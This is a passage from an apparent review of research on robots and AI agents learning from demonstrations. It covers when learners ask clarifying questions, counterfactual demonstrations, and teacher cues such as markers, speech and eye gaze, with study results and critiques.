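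Researchers can measure how much the questions help in coding tasks, because automated tests show whether the resulting program works. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026), in *Asking What Matters*, removed information from software problem reports and let various models ask about what was missing. A simulated user answered from the complete report, and the same coding agent then attempted every task.

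| Who asked the questions | Questions per task | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 22.4% |
| GPT-5 nano | 5.2 | 29.6% |
| GPT-5 | 5.1 | 35.6% |
| A small model trained to ask | 3.0 | 36.8% |
| The same model, trained without a reward for answerable questions | 2.5 | 24.4% |
| Nobody, but the agent had the complete report | 0 | 41.6% |

The trained model recovered three quarters of the loss caused by the missing information and asked about 40% fewer questions than GPT-5. It asked more often about the error itself, the kind of information most closely associated with success. Training without the reward for answerable questions removed nearly all the benefit. A model trained that way might ask what order parts of a program run in internally, which someone reporting a problem is unlikely to know. The simulated user was always willing to answer and knew everything in the complete report,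 so real users may give less useful answers.

### Costs for the teacher

Cakmak (2010), in *Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners*, reports that people found a robot more intelligent, more engaging and easier to teach when it asked questions than when it only received examples. But *Active Learning with Mixed Query Types in Learning from Demonstration* cites evidence that constant questions make the interaction unpleasant. It also cites an earlier proposal to let the teacher decide when the robot may ask. The robot Simon worked this way, waiting until the teacher said "Do you have any questions?" Cakmak and Thomaz add that teachers sometimes ignore questions they consider bad, so a poor question can waste time without getting an answer.

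Asking more questions doesn't reliably produce better results. In *PACT* (2026), which tested human-robot assistance, the method that asked most often was accurate, but methods that had learned when to ask did well with fewer questions. *LHAW* (2026) used a language model to judge agents' questions during long tasks. GPT-5.2 asked for too much clarification in 38% of the trials in which it asked anything, while Gemini models asked for too little in 31%.

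The wording of a question can also restrict the answer. Nearly all of Simon's teachers answered its label queries with a plain yes or no. One later wrote that the answer was yes only for a full box of cereal. A robot that recorded only the spoken yes would have learned to pour that way from any box. An answer can leave the intent underdetermined, as a demonstration can, because the teacher has one situation in mind and the learner has to decide which other situations the answer covers.

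### Ambiguities the learner misses

A learner can ask about a feature only if it represents that feature in some way. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) points out that the usual approach to learning rewards assumes someone specifies the relevant features before the robot is used. If nobody lists the cloth's colour, a robot that works from such a list won't ask about it. De Haan and colleagues' expert queries had a similar limit, since they could only help the learner choose between causes it already represented.

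A long list of features doesn't fully solve this. Merker and colleagues instructed their language model to reject any feature whose effect on the task was unclear. This spares the teacher pointless questions, but it also excludes some doubtful cases where a question would be most useful. For example, the learner would never ask about forks, even if the teacher had an unusual preference about them.

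Their variance test has another weakness. It flags features that vary a lot, so if every cloth is yellow, it would classify the colour as something the teacher had carefully controlled. The robot would then ask about the laptop but not the cloth.

*CLARA* (2026) reports that vision-language models overestimate how well they understand vague commands unless they receive specific guidance. Success rates can hide this overconfidence. *EgoUseBench* (2026) examined how agents succeeded at ambiguous tasks on websites. In 20 of the 23 successes by one model, Terra, at least two plausible interpretations still called for different choices when the model acted. Terra had picked the right item without enough information to identify it, and an engineer who looked only at the results would see no reason to make it ask questions.

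Repeated demonstrations can stop a learner from asking the question it needs. Suppose the learner in the green-ball room asks a question only if it expects to gain at least half a bit of information. After one green ball, it expects to gain 0.81 bits by asking about a red ball, so it asks and finds out that colour doesn't matter. After three green balls from the box at hand, it is 96% sure that the answer would be no, so it expects to gain only 0.22 bits and never asks.

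## Tests of counterfactual demonstrations and stated reasons

After seeing three green balls, the learner in the green-ball room was too sure about the colour to ask about it. Someone could still swap the green ball for a red one, see whether the robot behaves differently, and ask the teacher whether it should. A *counterfactual demonstration* is behaviour shown or generated for a scene that differs from the original in a chosen way, to test whether the difference matters.

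Researchers also use the word "counterfactual" more loosely. In work on demonstrations it can refer to:

- how a robot would have acted in an edited version of the scene
- actions the teacher may have meant to perform but didn't
- demonstrations that researchers deliberately mismatch with the task during training
- what a learner would have expected to see, which a teacher can then contradict

These ideas address different problems, so a good result for one is little evidence for the others.

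### The glass mug

*Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation* (Peng, Netanyahu and colleagues, 2023) describes a robot that learned to fetch ceramic and metal mugs in a factory but crashes while fetching a glass one in its new owner's home. The owner can't tell whether the mug's material, its position or the coffee table caused the crash. The robot also has no way to determine whether the material should matter, because the owner may want it to treat all mugs alike or may think of the glass one as a cup.

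Their method combines what each of them knows:

1. The robot attempts the task, and the user says whether it succeeded.
2. If it failed, the user demonstrates the task once in the same scene.
3. The system edits the image of the scene, for example by making the mug ceramic, and runs the unchanged policy on the result. It searches for the smallest edit that makes the policy act as the user did, within a set tolerance at every step.
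4. The user watches the failed run and the successful run in the edited scene, then says whether the changed feature should matter.
5. If it shouldn't, the system copies the user's demonstration with other values of that feature, keeps the actions the same, and fine-tunes the policy on the copies.

The edit identifies a feature the policy depends on, and the user's answer adds the missing information about intent. In a simulator with 81 colours, a single demonstration becomes 81 if the user says the object's colour is irrelevant, or 6,561 if the user says the colours of two objects are.

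Peng and colleagues tested the idea with 20 people in three simulated environments: a simple navigation task, a grid with keys and doors, and VIMA (a tabletop simulator with 29 shapes and 81 colours). Each person judged 12 failures, giving 240 responses. Participants watched the robot fail and named the features they thought were responsible. They then saw the robot succeed in an edited version of the scene and answered again.

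Participants' answers were significantly more accurate after they saw the edited scene (p < 0.001 in every environment), with the largest gain in VIMA. The paper calls this a between-subjects comparison, but in its procedure the same people answer before and after, so seeing the task a second time may have helped. An improvement was also likely because the edited scene differs from the original in the feature that participants had to name.

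In an earlier pilot, five people tried to identify the relevant features in VIMA without seeing any edited scenes, and none beat chance. Two listed too many features because they weren't sure what would affect the robot. For "pick up the flower and put it on the pan", they added the colours of both objects. The other three listed too few because they didn't imagine other scenes. When the task was to put an object on a blue pan, they named the pan's colour but not its shape, because they assumed the target would be a pan.

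In some of the main study's tasks, the changed feature mattered. For example, the goal might be to go to the blue object, and the edit made that object red. Participants correctly rejected such changes 79% of the time. In the other cases, the system would presumably have generated demonstrations that teach the robot to ignore a feature it needs. The instructions also stated the goal, so participants didn't have to work out their own preferences, as the owner of the glass mug would.

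Peng and colleagues then fine-tuned policies using feedback of different accuracy. They varied the correct feature as often as participants had identified it, and a random feature the rest of the time. Participants answered more accurately after seeing the edited scenes, and policies fine-tuned with feedback of that accuracy performed better.

The method requires a list of features that might change and an editor that can change them. In the study, a program supplied the demonstration that a user would have to give at home. The system also searched exhaustively, using privileged information about the order of the objects. With two objects in VIMA, there are 216 ways to change one shape or colour and 16,144 ways to change two, and each edit requires another run of the policy. Users also cannot express preferences such as "blue or green, but not red".

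The process also starts only when the user reports a failure. In a house with only yellow cloths, a robot that has learned "pick up the yellow cloth" never fails, so the system never prompts the user about the colour.

### Actions the teacher may have meant

In *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning*, Sagheb and Losey (2025) leave the scene alone and consider alternatives to the teacher's actions. Someone who uses a joystick to teach a robot air hockey will sometimes miss the puck, and ordinary cloning treats the misses as correct. Their method, Counter-BC, assumes that the intended action lies within a distance Δ of the demonstrated one. The learner may choose any action in that range, and training encourages it to choose one confidently. The loss is

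L = −Σ Σ π̂(a′|s) log π(a′|s)

The outer sum runs over the demonstrated pairs of state s and action a, and the inner sum over the actions a′ within Δ of a. Here π is the policy, and π̂ is the same policy with its probabilities rescaled to add up to 1 within the range. The loss is lowest when the policy puts nearly all its probability on one action inside the range.

Suppose a teacher passes through almost the same position three times, at speeds of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6. If Δ is 0.2, any speed between 0.4 and 0.5 is within Δ of all three, so the policy can always move at 0.45 and the differences count as noise. If Δ is 0.1, no speed is within Δ of all three. If Δ is very large, the demonstrations don't constrain the policy at all.

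Twenty people taught a physical robot arm to play air hockey, each giving two minutes of demonstrations. Sagheb and Losey trained and tested each method 50 times on between 10 and 160 seconds of the pooled data. Counter-BC hit the puck significantly more often than ordinary cloning and two methods that give more weight to consistent demonstrations. In simulations, it beat ordinary cloning by 10% at crossing an intersection, 39% at balancing a pole and 21% at moving a can. It beat cloning by 2,370% at car racing, probably mostly because cloning did so badly there.

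The designer has to choose Δ, and too large a value can make the policy worse than ordinary cloning. The method also assumes that all the teachers want the same thing, and it tends to settle on one route when several are good. It would not correct most incidental features. Starting at the other end of the table instead of the window end is more than a small adjustment, and the cloth stays yellow whichever nearby movement the learner chooses.

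### Deliberately mismatched demonstrations

Some robots can follow a new demonstration given as input without retraining, much as a language model uses examples in its prompt. But they may ignore the demonstration and do something familiar instead. In *JEDI*, Liang, He and colleagues (2026) try to prevent this by compressing each demonstration into a short numerical summary and training the summary to help predict the robot's next key moment, such as the gripper closing.

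The current camera image already reveals most of what the next key image will look like, so the system can predict fairly well while ignoring the summary. Liang and colleagues therefore also give it mismatched demonstrations during training, and add a penalty unless these make its predictions worse:

penalty = max(0, m + error with the right demonstration − error with the mismatched one)

The penalty disappears once the mismatched demonstration increases the error by at least the margin m. Some mismatched demonstrations show a different task in the same scene, and others show the same task done differently, such as putting two objects away in the opposite order.

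The table shows two tests on LIBERO's simulated household tasks. In the goal test, the robot had no written instruction and saw a demonstration of a goal other than its default one. In the order test, the instruction didn't give the order of the objects.

| Training | Reached the demonstrated goal | Followed the demonstrated order |
|---|---|---|
| Actions only | 34.1% | 52.2% |
| Prediction added | 46.3% | 56.2% |
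| Prediction and mismatched tasks | 69.7% | 57.4% |
| Prediction, mismatched tasks and mismatched methods | 74.9% | 84.1% |

Mismatched tasks taught the robot to attend to the goal but had little effect on whether it followed the demonstrated order. It learned to follow the order only when training included demonstrations with different orders. Some of this learning carried over to unlabelled differences. When the labels distinguished demonstrations only by order, the robot still matched the demonstrated grasp height in 70.5% of trials, compared with 52.2% for a system that used the same labels without prediction.

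These figures measure how faithfully a robot follows a demonstration, which can differ from how well it serves the teacher's intent. If a teacher puts the cup away before the plate only because the cup is closer, the full system will copy that order more reliably than the system trained on actions alone. The researchers chose to treat order as meaningful when they selected the mismatched examples.

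A written instruction can correct this. When the instruction specified one order and the demonstrations showed the other, the full system followed the instruction in 78.8% of trials and the actions-only system in 45.0%. In similar conflicts on a physical robot with one demonstration, the full system followed the instruction six times out of ten and the actions-only system four times out of ten, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

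### Contradicting what the learner expects

In *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Lee, Admoni and Simmons reverse the usual roles by having a robot demonstrate and a person learn. In their example, a delivery robot treats crossing mud as equivalent to taking three extra steps. It first shows a detour around some mud that adds two steps. The person learns that the robot prefers to avoid mud, but may think it would take a detour of any length to do so. The robot therefore picks a scene where the detour would add four steps, and drives through the mud. The person can now work out that the robot treats crossing mud as equivalent to between two and four extra steps.

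To choose demonstrations, the robot tracks which reward functions fit everything the person has seen. It samples some of them, works out what someone who believed each one would expect, and picks the demonstration that would rule out the most reward functions. The comparison method considers only paths that depart from the robot's best path by a single action, and people may never think of those.

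In an online study, 216 people watched five to seven demonstrations of each of three games and then predicted the robot's best path in new scenes. Choosing demonstrations to contradict people's expectations raised accuracy on the hardest tests from 37% to 44%, but lowered it on the easiest from 90% to 83%. Overall, accuracy did not differ significantly, and people reported more mental effort with the contradicting demonstrations. Lee and colleagues suggest that the first few demonstrations may have differed too much from what people expected.

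A person teaching a robot could use the same strategy. If they knew the robot expected a yellow cloth, they could deliberately pick up a blue one. This study doesn't test that, and the teacher would first need to know what the robot expects. Seeing the robot's current path didn't help the teachers in Merker and colleagues' study.

### Markers and spoken descriptions

Teachers can also give evidence of their reasons while demonstrating, much as developers can add explanations to a language model's example answers. In *CIVIL*, Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues (2025) have the teacher stick small printed markers on relevant objects and describe the task aloud, for example "pick up the cup". A camera tracks the markers, and a vision model locates the objects the teacher names or marks. The system then blacks out everything else in the images.

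The policy learns from these masked images, and part of its internal summary must match the markers' positions. A second network then learns to produce the same summary from the full images, so the robot needs neither markers nor speech after training.

Dai and colleagues planted misleading cues in four tasks for a physical robot arm. In one, the robot had to stir vegetables or scoop meat. A tomato can always stood near the pan when the pan held vegetables, and a sauce bottle when it held meat. In another, a yellow cup always stood behind the button that the robot had to press. The researchers broke these pairings in the tests. CIVIL succeeded more often than two comparison methods on every task.

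One of those methods, which also received information about the relevant objects, succeeded in less than 15% of trials. However, it had to detect the objects while the robot was moving and often missed them, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of knowing what mattered to the teacher.

A simulated task has a similar complication. The training demonstrations showed a red block on the left or right of a table, and the tests also placed it in the middle. After 120 demonstrations, CIVIL almost always picked up the block from the middle, while the other methods succeeded less than 20% of the time. But CIVIL had also trained on extra images of random arrangements, labelled with the block's position. Although those images showed no actions, they may have taught the robot to locate the block in places where it never appeared in the demonstrations.

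In the most practical test, ten people had five minutes to teach a robot to put a cup under a coffee machine, once with markers and speech and once without. They gave about 9 demonstrations with the extra information and 11 without it. The researchers then trained each method on seven minutes of the pooled data.

| | Markers and speech | Demonstrations alone |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations used in training | 13 | 15 |
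| Overall success | more than 77% | about 40% |
| Failed to pick up the cup | 15% | 48% |

The extra information was clearly worth the time it took. But some of the gain may not have come from a better reading of the teacher's intent. The cup always started in the same place, so imprecise movement may have caused many of the failures to pick it up. Eight of the ten participants had interacted with robots before, so complete novices might find the markers less intuitive.

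A marker or a spoken name identifies an object without showing which of its features matter. If a teacher says "pick up the cloth", the system can black out the lamp and the window, but the cloth in the masked image is still yellow. To rule out the colour, someone would have to say that it doesn't matter or show the robot a cloth of a different colour.

### Eye gaze

Eye tracking requires less effort from the teacher. In *GABRIL*, Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025) recorded where people looked while they played Atari games and drove in a simulator. They turned the gaze points into a soft map of each image, also giving some weight to where the person looked just before and after. During training, a penalty encourages the part of the policy that processes images to be most active where the person looked, and the finished policy doesn't need an eye tracker.

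The Atari data covered 15 games and 1,160 minutes of play. The researchers also made a version in which the screen displayed the previous action, as de Haan and colleagues had done. Using gaze improved on ordinary cloning by an average of 13.0% with the normal screen and 27.1% with the previous action displayed. An alternative that trained the policy to predict gaze as well as actions gained 5.2% and 12.8%. The paper's headline figure of 179% compares the gains of different methods and is not the improvement over cloning.

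The scores for individual games show how much harm the cue still did:

| Game | Cloning, normal screen | Cloning, planted cue | With gaze, normal screen | With gaze, planted cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frostbite | 1,652 | 991 | 1,888 | 1,602 |
| Qbert | 8,646 | 3,597 | 9,306 | 5,840 |
| DemonAttack | 734 | 263 | 1,123 | 437 |
| RoadRunner | 13,118 | 9,177 | 12,759 | 9,166 |

In Frostbite, training with gaze prevented most of the damage from the planted cue. In DemonAttack, gaze raised scores both with and without the cue, but the cue still reduced performance by 61%, compared with 64% without gaze. In 11 of the 15 games, the policy trained with gaze and the cue scored lower than ordinary cloning without the cue. Gaze reduced the damage in many games but seldom fully offset it.

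In the driving simulator, gaze improved the driving score by 8.2% on familiar routes and 8.5% on unfamiliar ones, more than any other method tested. The researchers trained only one model per method, so chance could account for some of the difference. They also say their method isn't designed to stop copycats.

### Do people's reasons match their actions?

None of these experiments directly tests whether what people named, marked or looked at guided them. Better performance is indirect evidence that these things were at least relevant. But gaze might help partly by making a network concentrate on small areas of the image. Training on gaze recorded at the wrong moments would help show how much the exact locations matter.

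The reasons people state may not match the features they actually use. In the pilot by Peng and colleagues, people left out features they took for granted and added others to be safe. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that teachers may forget an essential object or mention an irrelevant one, and that some visual cues are subconscious.

The theoretical argument for using gaze assumes that irrelevant features don't affect where an expert looks, but Banayeeanzade and colleagues concede that even experts can get distracted. They discarded recordings in which the person was distracted or performed badly, so ordinary gaze data may be less reliable than theirs. People can also react to something at the edge of their vision without looking straight at it.

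A mismatch between a teacher's stated reasons and what guided the movement isn't always a problem. Suppose a teacher starts wiping at the window end because the sink is there, and glances at the window each time. Both gaze data and de Haan and colleagues' search for causes would keep the window as a cue. If asked, the teacher might say that the starting point doesn't matter, which would be a poor account of what guided the movement but a good account of the intent.

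In other cases, gaze could be the better guide. A teacher might say only "wipe up the crumbs" while repeatedly glancing at a laptop to keep the wet cloth away from it. A robot that had both the words and the gaze could ask about the laptop, since the teacher looked at it but never mentioned it.

Researchers could run a crossed test on the teacher by moving the sink, handing over a blue cloth or taking the laptop away, and seeing whether the teacher's movements change. This would show which features guide the teacher, but the teacher would still have to say which of them the robot should follow.
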